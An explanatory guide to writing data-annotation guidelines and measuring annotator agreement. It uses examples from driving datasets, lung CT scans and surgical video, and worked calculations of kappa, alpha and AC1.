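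A better rule would apply the tolerance to each edge and scale it with the object's size, for example "each edge within 1 pixel of the object's edge, or within 2% of the object's width or height if that is more". The largest permitted box around the small vehicle would then be 17 by 17 pixels, with an IoU of 0.78. Some disagreement over small objects will remain, because one pixel is about as precise as anyone can be when the edges are blurred.

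The minimum size has a similar weakness, because an annotator who draws a vehicle 15 pixels wide one pixel too narrow will conclude that it is too small to label. An author should also be careful about reusing the minimum for another class, because a distant pedestrian 30 pixels high may be only 10 pixels wide and would fail a 15-by-15 rule.

### Why "at least 20% visible" needs a guess

The same researchers excluded vehicles that were less than 20% visible, a threshold they took to match the instructions for nuImages, a companion dataset to nuScenes. Even with a numerical threshold, annotators have to estimate how much of the vehicle is hidden to work out what percentage is visible.

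Suppose 900 pixels of a parked car show from behind a van. The annotator should label the car if the whole of it would cover 4,000 pixels, because 22.5% is then visible, but leave it out if it would cover 5,000, because only 18% is. That could be the difference between a hatchback and an estate, and the van may be hiding the part that would show which it is.

PASCAL VOC's 2011 guidelines avoid this problem by giving a reason for the threshold. Annotators skip an object if less than 10–20% of it is visible, "such that you cannot be sure what class it is". A lone tyre could belong to a car or a truck, so it gets no label, but a face or a foot can only belong to a person. Annotators can judge from the visible pixels alone whether a part could belong to anything else. When a car is approaching a parked van, a visible foot also matters much more than its share of the body suggests.

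Annotators working on video may not have to guess. In nuScenes, an object keeps the same size throughout its track, the series of boxes that follow it from frame to frame. If the car emerges from behind the van two seconds later, the annotator can measure it then and use that size in the earlier frames. A rule for video should therefore specify whether annotators may look at other frames. If some do and others don't, they will disagree, and the cause won't be visible in the labels.

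### A size threshold in lung scans

Lung nodules are small round spots on a chest scan that are usually harmless but sometimes cancerous. The Lung Image Database Consortium, a group of American research centres, set a 3-millimetre threshold for annotating them in its widely used public collection of CT scans. Its radiologists outlined nodules of at least that size on every slice where they appeared. They marked only the centre of smaller nodules, and left out those that were clearly benign.

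The upper size limit for nodules is an example of a domain rule that a guideline can miss. By convention, radiologists call a spot larger than 30 millimetres a "mass" instead of a nodule. A guideline that asks for "all nodules" would seem complete to a layperson, but a radiologist who followed it literally would leave out the largest and most suspicious spots.

Whether a nodule meets a size threshold also depends on how it is measured. The consortium used the greatest diameter in the plane of the scan. The Fleischner Society, an international body of chest-imaging specialists, advises doctors to average the long and short diameters. Its 2017 guidance generally recommends no routine follow-up for a single solid nodule under 6 millimetres in a low-risk patient. A nodule measuring 7 by 3 millimetres is above that threshold by its greatest diameter, but below it by its average diameter of 5 millimetres.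 If a guideline requires annotators to mark "nodules of 6 mm or more" without defining the diameter, two competent radiologists can disagree about whether to mark this nodule.

Measurement error matters as much for nodules in chest CT scans as it does for distant cars. A pixel in these scans is typically about 0.7 millimetres wide, so a 6-millimetre nodule spans eight or nine pixels. An outline that is one pixel too tight on each side reduces the measured diameter to 4.6 millimetres, and one that is a pixel too loose on each side increases it to 7.4.

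Annotators can apply a rule with a time threshold only if they can see the earlier images. For example, doctors have traditionally considered a solid nodule benign if it has not grown for two years. If the labelling tool shows only one scan, annotators cannot apply this rule, however clearly it is written, so the guideline's author has to supply the older scans or choose another test.

### Labelling broadly and filtering later

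Many of these thresholds would do less damage if developers applied them with software after labelling. Annotators could then label everything they recognise and record each object's size and visibility, instead of leaving out every vehicle under 15 pixels or less than 20% visible. The researchers who relabelled KITTI suggested this.

The nuScenes organisers filtered one set of labels differently for two baseline detectors, so nobody had to annotate anything twice. For the detector that used only camera images, they removed training labels with a visibility below 40%. For the one that used lidar, they kept only objects that at least one laser point had hit.

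However, Fong and colleagues report that the organisers discarded every box containing no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. A developer who later wants to test how well a camera detects such objects cannot recover those boxes. If the organisers had kept the boxes and recorded a count of zero points for each, users could have excluded them and still restored them later.

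Annotators still have to guess visibility under this approach. But a wrong guess now puts an object on the wrong side of a threshold that developers can change, whereas under a strict rule it deletes the object. Annotators can also make their guesses more consistent by drawing one box around the visible part and another around the estimated whole, so that software can calculate the visible fraction. For the scooter rider described earlier, boxes of 4,800 and 10,800 pixels give 44%. Annotators may still estimate the hidden part differently, but reviewers can see where they differ.

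Broad labelling takes longer, and much of the extra time goes on tiny or half-hidden objects, which annotators find hardest to agree on. "Everything you recognise" is also a vague instruction, so the guideline still needs a minimum threshold for labelling, preferably well below any that developers are likely to use. A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between labelling more objects per image and labelling more images.

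Filters also let people choose flattering results. KITTI sorts its objects into easy, medium and hard by their height and how much of them is hidden or cut off. According to Fong and colleagues, most papers compare only cars of medium difficulty and so ignore a large part of the dataset. A team that plans to filter should set the thresholds for its safety tests before it sees the scores.

### Choosing a default by the cost of being wrong

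When the image does not settle a question, the guideline author has to decide which mistake annotators should risk, because the possible mistakes are rarely equally harmful. The verification specialist warned that an undersized box misleads collision avoidance. The car may plan a path through space that a person's hidden legs occupy. An oversized box may make the car brake or swerve unnecessarily, but that is usually less harmful. A default of "include the part you believe is there" therefore makes sense for a box that the planning software will use.

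Suppose annotators cannot see a person's feet, and *p* is the chance that the person is riding a scooter. Let *M* be the harm from labelling a rider as a pedestrian, and *F* the harm from labelling a pedestrian as a rider. "Rider" is the better default if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. If the first mistake is four times as harmful as the second, the default should be "rider" whenever *p* is above one in five. Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but safety engineers can estimate them far better than an annotator with 20 seconds per image.

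A cautious default label can also cause harm. If most people with hidden feet and a hand on a handlebar are walking, the default adds many false riders to the training set, and the model will learn to mistake pedestrians for riders. Needless braking can then cause a rear-end collision. The sample rule includes a "feet hidden" tick so that developers can remove the doubtful cases from training or count them separately in a test.

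Annotators can avoid the trade-off in box size by drawing the most accurate box they can and leaving engineers to add a safety margin in the planning software. Engineers can then widen the margin at higher speeds or in poor visibility, which would be hard if each annotator had already added a few pixels for safety.

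## Text, pictures and checking: what improves annotation

Annotators can misapply even a well-drafted rule, so it also matters how a guideline presents its rules and whether anyone checks the results. The largest experiments on both questions come from a Heidelberg team working with images of keyhole surgery. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions of the same instructions. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined whether annotation companies' internal checks catch the errors that remain.

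### Three versions of the same instructions

The task was to outline every surgical instrument in still frames from videos of bowel operations. The researchers picked about half of the 234 frames by hand to cover conditions such as crossing instruments, motion blur or poor lighting, and drew the rest at random. They wrote three versions of the instructions as slides.

| Version | Length | Content |
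|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | definitions and the most common cases |
| Extended text | 10 slides, 446 words | adds counter-examples and uncommon cases, in words |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | adds captioned pictures, including pictures of rare cases |

A surgical needle shows how the versions differ. The minimal text defines an instrument as a long, rigid object that is inside the patient and handled from outside. A needle arguably fits this definition, so an annotator who outlines one breaks no stated rule. The extended text lists needles as a counter-example, because the surgeon holds the needle with another instrument. The picture version also shows a needle with a red cross on it.

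Of the 864 annotators, 156 worked for four annotation companies and 708 were freelancers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Each annotator saw only one version of the instructions, and nobody answered questions about it. Every provider labelled each frame four times under each version, which produced 14,040 annotated images.

Rädsch and colleagues used the Dice score to compare the results with high-quality reference outlines. The score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Partial overlaps get a higher Dice score than IoU. The scooter rider's two boxes, for example, have an IoU of 0.44 and a Dice score of 0.62.

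They called a Dice score of zero a severe error, meaning that the annotator missed an instrument or outlined something that was not one. This measure matters more for safety, since leaving a pedestrian without a box is usually a worse error than drawing a box slightly too wide.

### Pictures helped, but longer text did not

The extended text did not improve annotation significantly over the minimal text. Across the five providers, the median change in severe errors was a 0.4% increase, and the median Dice score stayed the same. However, one provider made 31.7% fewer severe errors with the extended text, and another made 14.8% more.

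Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five providers, by 13.6% to 52.3% compared with the extended text. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between images and between annotators, the odds of a severe error (the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one) were 0.37 times as high with pictures as with minimal text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). For an annotator with a 20% chance of a severe error with minimal text, that would mean a chance of about 8.5% with pictures.

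Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. The pictures made no significant difference to how accurately annotators outlined an instrument once they had found it. The pictures therefore seem to have helped annotators decide what to outline, a decision that ambiguous and missing rules leave open.

The pictures alone may not explain the improvement, because the picture version also had more than twice as many words as the extended text and covered additional rare cases. The order of the rounds is a smaller concern. Every provider worked with minimal text first and pictures last, at least ten days apart, so something else could have improved in the meantime. But the extended text came in the middle and brought no general improvement, which makes this explanation less likely.

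The experiment does not show why the longer text failed, but words may be a poor way to explain an unfamiliar object. For example, the extended text discusses trocars, the tubes through which surgeons pass other instruments. Trocars are often transparent and hard to spot, and a layperson who has never seen one may learn little from three more sentences about them.

The result comes from a single kind of image task, which the researchers chose partly because untrained freelancers could do it, so it is weak evidence about labels that require specialist judgement. The researchers did not train any models on the labels, so the effect of the better instructions on a model is unknown. The company understand.ai, which had employed Tim Rädsch, provided the annotations and part of the funding. This commercial interest is less of a reason for caution about the effect of pictures than about another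 finding, that the odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for company annotators as for freelancers.

### What annotators ask for and what competitions publish

Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed professional annotators at five companies and kept 298 responses after removing careless ones. Respondents named unclear instructions as a cause of problems more often than lapses in concentration (50%), poor data (45%) or anything else. Most wanted the people who write instructions to spend more time on them. The questionnaire may have encouraged these answers, since it was titled "Labeling Instructions Survey" and introduced as a way to help improve such instructions.

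The annotators expected both longer text and pictures to help, but the experiment supported this only for pictures. When annotators report that a rule is unclear, a team should probably believe them but test the remedy they suggest.

The same paper examined international competitions in medical image analysis, whose organisers must publish a design document with a section for the labelling instructions. The competitions registered in 2020 and 2021 included 96 tasks, but the researchers excluded 20 whose organisers had a good reason to withhold the instructions, such as preventing cheating. The organisers of 58 of the remaining 76 tasks (76%) reported no instructions. The annotators may still have had some, but a developer who uses the data cannot tell, for example, whether they were supposed to label needles.

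### What internal checks catch

At many annotation companies, an experienced worker reviews each annotation and corrects it before delivery. Customers normally receive only the corrected version. For the 2024 study, Rädsch and colleagues obtained both the original and corrected versions through a software company that handles annotation projects. They presented the work as an ordinary order so that the annotation companies would not make a special effort.

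The study covers 57,648 masks (images with outlined instruments), 924 annotators and 34 checkers. It uses the same 234 frames, the same three sets of instructions and the same number of freelancers as the 2022 study, so it almost certainly includes the same annotations and should not count as independent evidence that pictures help. It adds checked versions of the annotations and a further round of company annotation on 4,050 frames.

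The table shows the rate of severe errors before and after checking.

| Company | Minimal text | Extended text | Extended text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

The researchers conclude that internal checks bring marginal improvements at best. This is fair for Companies 1 and 4, but it somewhat understates the benefit at Companies 2 and 3, where checkers with the fuller instructions removed between about a sixth and a third of severe errors. The researchers base their conclusion partly on the median Dice score, which rose by less than 2% even at the companies where it improved. A median is a poor test of checking when most outlines are already good, because a checker could correct every severe error and hardly change it.

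Checkers worked from the same instructions as the annotators. With minimal text, the severe error rate averaged about 20% both before and after checking, and at Company 2 it rose. A checker who has no rule about needles can only replace the annotator's guess with another. With the extended text, the average fell from 19% to about 16% after checking. Longer text may therefore help checkers even if annotators gain little from it, although four companies are too few to be sure.

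At all four companies, annotators whose instructions included pictures made fewer severe errors, even without checking, than annotators who had minimal text and whose work was checked. A team with a limited budget should therefore improve its instructions before it pays for more checking. This result does not show that checking can be dropped, because the annotators knew that someone would review their work and might have been less careful otherwise.

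Company 1's checkers changed about one image in three, while Company 4's changed one in ten. Yet Company 4 delivered better labels with both the extended text and the pictures. A buyer therefore learns little from the number of corrections a supplier makes.

In the additional round, for which everyone had the picture instructions, checkers were more likely to improve an image if the instruments were dark, crossed each other, were partly hidden by the background or had smoke in front of them. Blood, reflections and overexposure did not significantly change the odds. The analysis counted any improvement, however small, and difficult images presumably gave checkers more to correct.

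Rädsch and colleagues suggest training a model to find the difficult images and sending those to the checkers. For driving data, checkers would concentrate on pedestrians at dusk, overlapping people in crowds and riders behind vans, instead of a random 5% of the work. Checking a small random sample is still worthwhile, because annotators who misread a rule can also mislabel easy images.

### When words are enough

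A smaller experiment suggests that pictures are not always necessary. For *In Search of Ambiguity*, Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2022) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether images contained a dog, a "fake dog" or a "toy dog". Each of the three questions had two possible intended meanings, which made six tasks. In one, wolves and foxes counted as dogs because the imagined customer was training a system to avoid animals.

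Accuracy across the six tasks averaged 72% with no examples, 78% with randomly chosen examples, and 86% when the instructions included pictures of ambiguous cases with the correct answers. Short verbal tags for the same cases, such as "cartoon dog", averaged 89% and beat the pictures in every task. Tags and pictures together also averaged 89%. Only nine workers completed each version of each task, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the small gap between tags and pictures could be due to chance.

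The two experiments are compatible if examples help mainly by identifying cases annotators would otherwise get wrong. Few people can picture a trocar as easily as a cartoon dog. If so, a driving guideline most needs pictures for unfamiliar objects, such as unusual cargo cycles, and for distinctions that are hard to put into words.

Examples also helped workers label cases the instructions did not mention. After learning that robot dogs did not count, most workers rejected stuffed toys too, and accuracy on the toys rose from 22% to at least 89%. Guidelines therefore do not need to illustrate every possible object. Wolves and foxes remained difficult, with accuracy between 44% and 74%, probably because workers had to recognise the species before applying the rule.

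Language models may benefit more from long written instructions than people do. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) reports that, on every dataset, models labelled text substantially better with the full human guidelines than with a minimal prompt. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), models always did better with guidelines that researchers had refined over several rounds than with a first draft. Both papers studied text tasks, so they don't contradict the surgical result, but a team that uses both people and models may need to present the same rules in two formats.

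### Illustrated guidelines for specialists

Radiotherapy offers some evidence on specialist judgement, because doctors must outline the tissue they intend to irradiate. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials*, describe a cervical cancer trial that introduced a pictorial atlas. The average number of outlines that followed the protocol rose from 1.8 to 2.7 out of four. They also cite *Dosimetric impact of inter-observer variability for 3D conformal radiotherapy*, a rectal cancer study in which four oncologists outlined ten scans before and after receiving shared guidelines. The agreement index rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but no comparison group repeated the task without the guidelines, so practice may account for part of the gain.

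Specialists can still differ widely when they have good instructions. *Technical Advances and Pitfalls in Head and Neck Radiotherapy* describes a trial whose organisers had debated and formalised clear written guidelines, yet reviewers found no case that followed the protocol without variation. Patients' anatomy differs too much for a doctor to just copy a model drawing.

Specialists also apply rules they learned elsewhere. Chang and colleagues point out that gynaecological, prostate and anal cancer guidelines set the lower border of the same group of lymph nodes at three different levels. The researchers expect a doctor who is used to one convention to keep following it, whatever the trial protocol requires. An author writing guidelines for experts should find out which conventions they already use and state where the new rule differs.

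### Piloting a guideline

Recent studies have mostly assumed, rather than tested, that better instructions help. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) suggests that more detailed guidelines could reduce disagreement over image flaws, but the study deliberately used minimal ones. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) likewise assumes that clear instructions reduced errors, although annotators still systematically misread some rules. A driving team cannot be confident that the surgical result applies to its images, so it should run a small experiment before labelling at scale.

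The pilot should concentrate on hard cases. For *SPOT* (2025), a collection of online conversations, three annotators independently labelled ten challenging cases, and the researchers revised the rules where the answers differed. Annotators can also help find such cases. One of Pradhan and colleagues' workers submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", which taught the researchers that the term refers to small breeds. Workers who could see earlier submissions produced valid examples 93% of the time, compared with 60% for those who worked alone, though each group supplied only 15 examples.

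The guideline's author and a safety engineer should agree on the correct answers before the pilot starts. They cannot rely on a majority vote among workers, because in two of the six dog tasks most of the nine workers typically chose the wrong answer for ambiguous images.

Next, separate groups should label the same cases under different versions of the instructions. *CounterCount* (2026), which tests how well people and models count things in altered images, has a good design for this. Two groups went through the same qualification and used the same interface, but only one saw a sentence warning that some images were altered. For the scooter rule, one group could get only the text, and the other could get the same text with two pictures, one of a person with a foot on the scooter and one of a person walking beside it. The team should assign people to groups at random and run both groups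 at the same time.

When comparing errors, the number of annotators matters more than the number of labels. Suppose two groups each have five people who label 100 scooter riders each. If one person in the first group misreads the rule and nobody in the second does, the error rates are 20% and zero. Each group has produced 500 labels, but the whole difference comes from one person. Twenty-five people per group, labelling 20 riders each, would be a much better test for the same amount of labelling. Agreement scores can help find the cases where annotators disagreed, but the team also needs to read their questions and comments to learn why.

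The team should then revise the instructions and test them again on new annotators. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators labelled three batches and updated the guidelines after discussing each one. Their agreement rose every time, and rose most after they rewrote an unclear section. However, the two had talked through every disagreement, so they might have agreed more even with the old text.

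In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on whether a text was stigmatising in 62% of cases. When a newcomer joined two of them in the next round, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the texts, and the other two in 30% and 25%. The experienced annotators had probably developed a shared understanding that the guideline did not fully convey.

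In-house annotators are convenient for early rounds, especially when a team has no direct contact with its outside annotators. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) used comments from internal annotators to revise the guidelines and video tutorials for external ones. But in-house staff may already know what the labels are for, and can fill gaps in the guidelines that would stop an outsider. The last round of a pilot should therefore use people from the company that will do the labelling.

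## Measuring agreement on category labels

When several people label the same items in a pilot, the simplest measure of agreement is how often their labels match. If a class is rare, as many dangerous ones are, this rate can be high even though the annotators disagree about most of the items that might belong to that class.

Suppose two annotators separately judge the same 1,000 image crops, each cut from a street scene and showing one person. For each crop, they answer yes or no to whether the person is a "relevant pedestrian", a term the guideline doesn't define.

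| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| A says no | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of items, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. But in 900 of those matches, neither annotator marked the person as relevant. Of the 100 crops where at least one did, they agree on only 40.

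### Correcting for chance

Two people who label at random still agree some of the time. If each tosses a coin for every crop, they will match on about half. If each says no to 93% of the crops, chosen at random, they will match on about 87%, because most crops will get a no from both.

Chance agreement is the share of items on which the labels would match if each annotator kept the same proportions of yes and no but assigned them at random. In the example, both would say yes on 0.07 × 0.07 of the crops and no on 0.93 × 0.93, which adds up to 0.870, or 87%. The annotators' 94% agreement is therefore only about 7 percentage points above chance.

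Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how far two annotators got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), or 0.54. If yes and no had been equally common, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

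If the team then clarifies the rule and the four counts become 65, 5, 5 and 925, kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.92. Percent agreement rises from 94% to 99%, which looks like a small gain on an already good result.

Kappa does not show whether one annotator applies a label more often than the other. If A had marked 60 crops that B left out, and B had marked none that A left out, with the other counts unchanged, kappa would still be about 0.55. But A would be reading "relevant" much more broadly than B, which is a different problem from each annotator marking 30 crops that the other leaves out. A team should always publish the table of counts along with the score.

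### More annotators, ordered grades and gaps

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If *n* people label an item and *n*ⱼ of them choose class *j*, that share is the sum of *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) over the classes, divided by *n*(*n* − 1). If four out of five people say yes and one says no, the share is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. The observed agreement is the average of these shares over all items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives chance agreement as the sum of the squared overall class proportions, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

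Both scores treat every disagreement as equally bad, which is wrong for ordered grades. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement according to how far apart the two grades are:

> weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of weight × observed count) / (sum of weight × count expected by chance)

The sums run over every combination of grades, and matching grades have a weight of zero. Linear weights grow with the distance between grades, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that distance.

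Suppose two annotators grade the same 90 pedestrians as visible, partly hidden or mostly hidden. They each use every grade 30 times and disagree on 12 people. Their unweighted kappa is 0.80, whichever grades they confuse. Quadratic weights raise the score to 0.90 if all 12 disagreements are between neighbouring grades, and lower it to 0.60 if all 12 are between "visible" and "mostly hidden". Linear weights give 0.85 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. A team should choose the weights before it sees the labels, and report which it used.

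Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For categories with no order, observed disagreement is the share of same-item label pairs that differ, which is 0.06 in the example. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the items differ. There are 140 yes labels and 1,860 no labels, so this chance is 2 × 140 × 1,860 / (2,000 × 1,999), or 0.130, and alpha is 0.54. For ordered grades or measurements, both disagreement terms use the distance between two labels instead of only whether they differ.

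Alpha and kappa match here because A and B say yes equally often. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement scores for language data, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels. This is slightly loose, because alpha pools all annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa keeps each annotator's proportions separate. Alpha is closer to Fleiss' kappa, according to *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016). In its 81 simulated scenarios, the true values of the two differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

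Alpha's practical advantage is that it can handle missing labels, which are normal when a large job is divided among many people. Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels at random in three scenarios. Alpha stayed within 1% of the true value, while Fleiss' kappa, which has to drop every item with a missing label, was off by about a quarter. Alpha is this reliable only if the labels are missing at random. If annotators skip the crops they find hard, the remaining labels will make agreement look better than it is.

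| Score | Annotators | Labels | Copes with gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two | unordered classes | no |
| Weighted kappa | two | ordered grades | no |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more, the same number per item | unordered classes | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | any kind, given a suitable distance | yes, if each item has at least two labels |

These scores need one label per item from each annotator. When annotators draw their own boxes, a team first has to work out which boxes mark the same object.

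### How precise is a kappa of 0.54?

A different 1,000 crops would have given a somewhat different kappa. McHugh, in a widely used introduction to kappa for health researchers, gives an approximate standard error. With *P*ₒ for observed agreement, *P*ₑ for chance agreement and *N* for the number of items, it is:

> standard error = √( *P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ) / (*N*(1 − *P*ₑ)²) )

The standard error for the first table is 0.058. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.43 to 0.65. After the team clarifies the rule, the interval is 0.88 to 0.97, so the improvement is far too large to be due to sampling error.

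Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows that the formula many statistics packages use for more than two annotators is invalid for confidence intervals. Zapf and colleagues found in simulations that the resulting intervals missed the true value too often, even with 1,000 items. They recommend the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 1,000 crops from the original 1,000 with replacement, keeping all the labels for each crop together, and recalculates the score. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

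Krippendorff proposed a different resampling method for alpha, which a popular macro for the statistics packages SAS and SPSS uses. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues with 100 items, the method's nominal 95% confidence intervals typically contained the true value only 60% of the time.

None of these methods corrects for crops that resemble each other. Twenty frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one observation than to 20, so an interval calculated as if they were separate will be too narrow. With driving data, resampling whole drives is better than resampling single crops.

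### Sampling enough rare cases

If the team had checked only 100 crops, the same rates of agreement would have given counts of 4, 3, 3 and 90. Kappa would still be 0.54, but a single changed answer from one annotator could raise it to 0.64 or lower it to 0.42. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives the same warning about alpha in samples of 100 texts.

Rules of thumb for sample size usually specify the total number of items rather than the number of rare cases. McHugh suggests at least 30 comparisons. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans for infected joint replacements, used a published table that required 59 cases to test whether kappa exceeded 0.50. A sample of that size can include few rare cases. In 59 random street crops, for example, each annotator would mark about four relevant pedestrians.

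It is safer to plan the sample around the number of rare cases needed. Suppose a team expects annotators to agree on about 80% of scooter riders and wants to estimate that figure to within 8 percentage points. It needs about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.08², or 96 riders. If one person in 100 rides a scooter, a random sample would have to include about 9,600 people, and at least two annotators would need to label them all.

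The cheaper option is to look for likely cases, for example by running a detector with a very low threshold or choosing drives through districts with many rental scooters. The team should also include similar-looking people, such as pedestrians pushing a scooter, and not tell annotators how common riders are in the sample.

The team should not choose which cases to compare based on one annotator's answers. If B had checked only the 70 crops that A marked, the team would have found 30 disagreements but missed the 30 relevant pedestrians whom only B saw.

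A score from such an enriched sample does not apply to the whole dataset. Suppose two annotators each independently recognise 90% of scooter riders and wrongly mark 2% of other people as riders. In a sample where half the people are riders, their kappa is 0.78. In a random sample where one person in 100 is a rider, their kappa is 0.27, although their raw agreement rises from 89% to 96%.

A team can estimate the dataset's kappa by weighting the sample's counts. If scooter-rich scenes make up 2% of the dataset and 50% of the sample, the team multiplies their counts by 0.04 and the counts from ordinary scenes by 1.96. This estimate can be imprecise, because one disagreement in an ordinary scene counts as much as 49 in the scooter scenes. Reporting kappa separately for the two groups avoids this problem and is often more useful.

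### Is kappa unfair to rare classes?

Many researchers regard low kappas for rare classes as a defect of the score, and call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". In *Observational Equivalence*, four sets of texts with fewer than 14% positive labels had raw agreement above 85% but an alpha below 0.45. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated checks on laboratory samples, with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, almost the same as in the pedestrian example. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases.

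McHugh objects that the correction assumes annotators guess on every item, which trained people do not do. McHugh argues that researchers can safely rely on percent agreement if there is little guessing. That may be reasonable when both answers are common. It would be bad advice for the pedestrians, because annotators who never guess can still read "relevant" differently, and 94% agreement would not reveal the difference.

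The main alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two classes, this term is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of yes answers. AC1 is based on the idea that annotators guess only on items they find hard, so chance should never account for more than half of the agreement. In the pedestrian example, *q* is 0.07, the chance term is 0.130 and AC1 is 0.93.

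*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied both scores to diagnoses of personality disorders. AC1 ranged from 0.75 to 1, and kappa from 0 to 1. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, concluded that AC1 was superior because it was more stable and stayed close to percent agreement.

One of their cases is a good argument for kappa. Two raters interviewed ten patients. One rater diagnosed nobody with dependent personality disorder, and the other diagnosed one patient. They agreed on 90% of the patients, so AC1 was 0.89, but kappa was zero. The raters never agreed that a patient had the disorder, and these ten interviews contain no evidence that they could. Zero therefore seems the better score, provided readers take it to mean "no evidence of agreement on this class" and not "bad raters". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe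 on social media, also had kappas of zero where one annotator always chose the common class, and it reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together.

In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) tested the scores on simulated labels for seizures in newborn babies. Seizures take up little of a typical brain recording, and in one large collection the ratio of normal to seizure activity was about 50 to 1. They report that once the ratio exceeded about 10 to 1, AC1 stayed above 0.9 even when a rater got every seizure wrong, while kappa fell to zero. The formula puts the threshold nearer 21 to 1, but AC1 can still be high when raters agree on none of the rare cases. If A and B each marked 70 pedestrians and never the same one, AC1 would be 0.84 and kappa −0.08.

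The weakness also affected a practical test in which Kljajic and colleagues used agreement scores to tell simulated experts from simulated raters who made more errors. Kappa and AC1 did equally well with equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure samples. At a ratio of 25 to 1, the test's weighted accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with kappa but only 0.80 to 0.85 with AC1. Passing every rater would have given a weighted accuracy of 0.66.

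Another alternative is to drop the correction and look only at the rare class. Positive agreement is the probability that, when one annotator says yes, the other does too. It is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the two annotators' combined total of yeses, which for the pedestrians is 80/140, or 0.57. Negative agreement, the equivalent for noes, is 1,800/1,860, or 0.97. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) favour such figures, from which a doctor can see how likely a colleague is to confirm a particular finding.

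Positive agreement does not correct for chance, which is the usual objection to it. Two annotators who say yes at random to 90% of crops would score 0.90. This matters little for a rare class, because two who say yes at random to 7% would score only 0.07. Positive agreement also depends on how common the class is, as kappa does. The two annotators in the scooter-rider example would score 0.88 in the balanced sample and 0.30 in the random one.

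The two measures are closely related. When both annotators say yes equally often, kappa equals positive agreement corrected for chance, which here is (0.57 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or 0.54. The correction shrinks toward zero as the number of noes grows. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* uses this limit to define a kappa for tasks in which nobody can count the noes, such as marking spots on a scan.

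The low kappa for a rare class mostly reflects real labeling errors rather than a paradox. In the random sample from the scooter-rider example, each annotator correctly marks about nine people in every 1,000 as riders and wrongly marks about 20. Most of the people marked as riders are therefore not riders, and the low kappa of 0.27 is justified. For a safety-critical class, a team should report the four counts, positive agreement and kappa. AC1 adds little, and reporting it alone can hide the errors that matter most.

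### "Minimal" or "fair"?

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but the scales they use conflict. Sylolypavan and colleagues use two scales in their study of intensive-care consultants, describing a kappa of 0.38 among specialists reading brain recordings as "minimal" agreement and a kappa of 0.383 among their own consultants as "fair".

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Fleiss | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
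| 0.38 | fair | poor | minimal |
| 0.54 | moderate | intermediate to good | weak |
| 0.78 | substantial | excellent | moderate |
| 0.92 | almost perfect | excellent | almost perfect |

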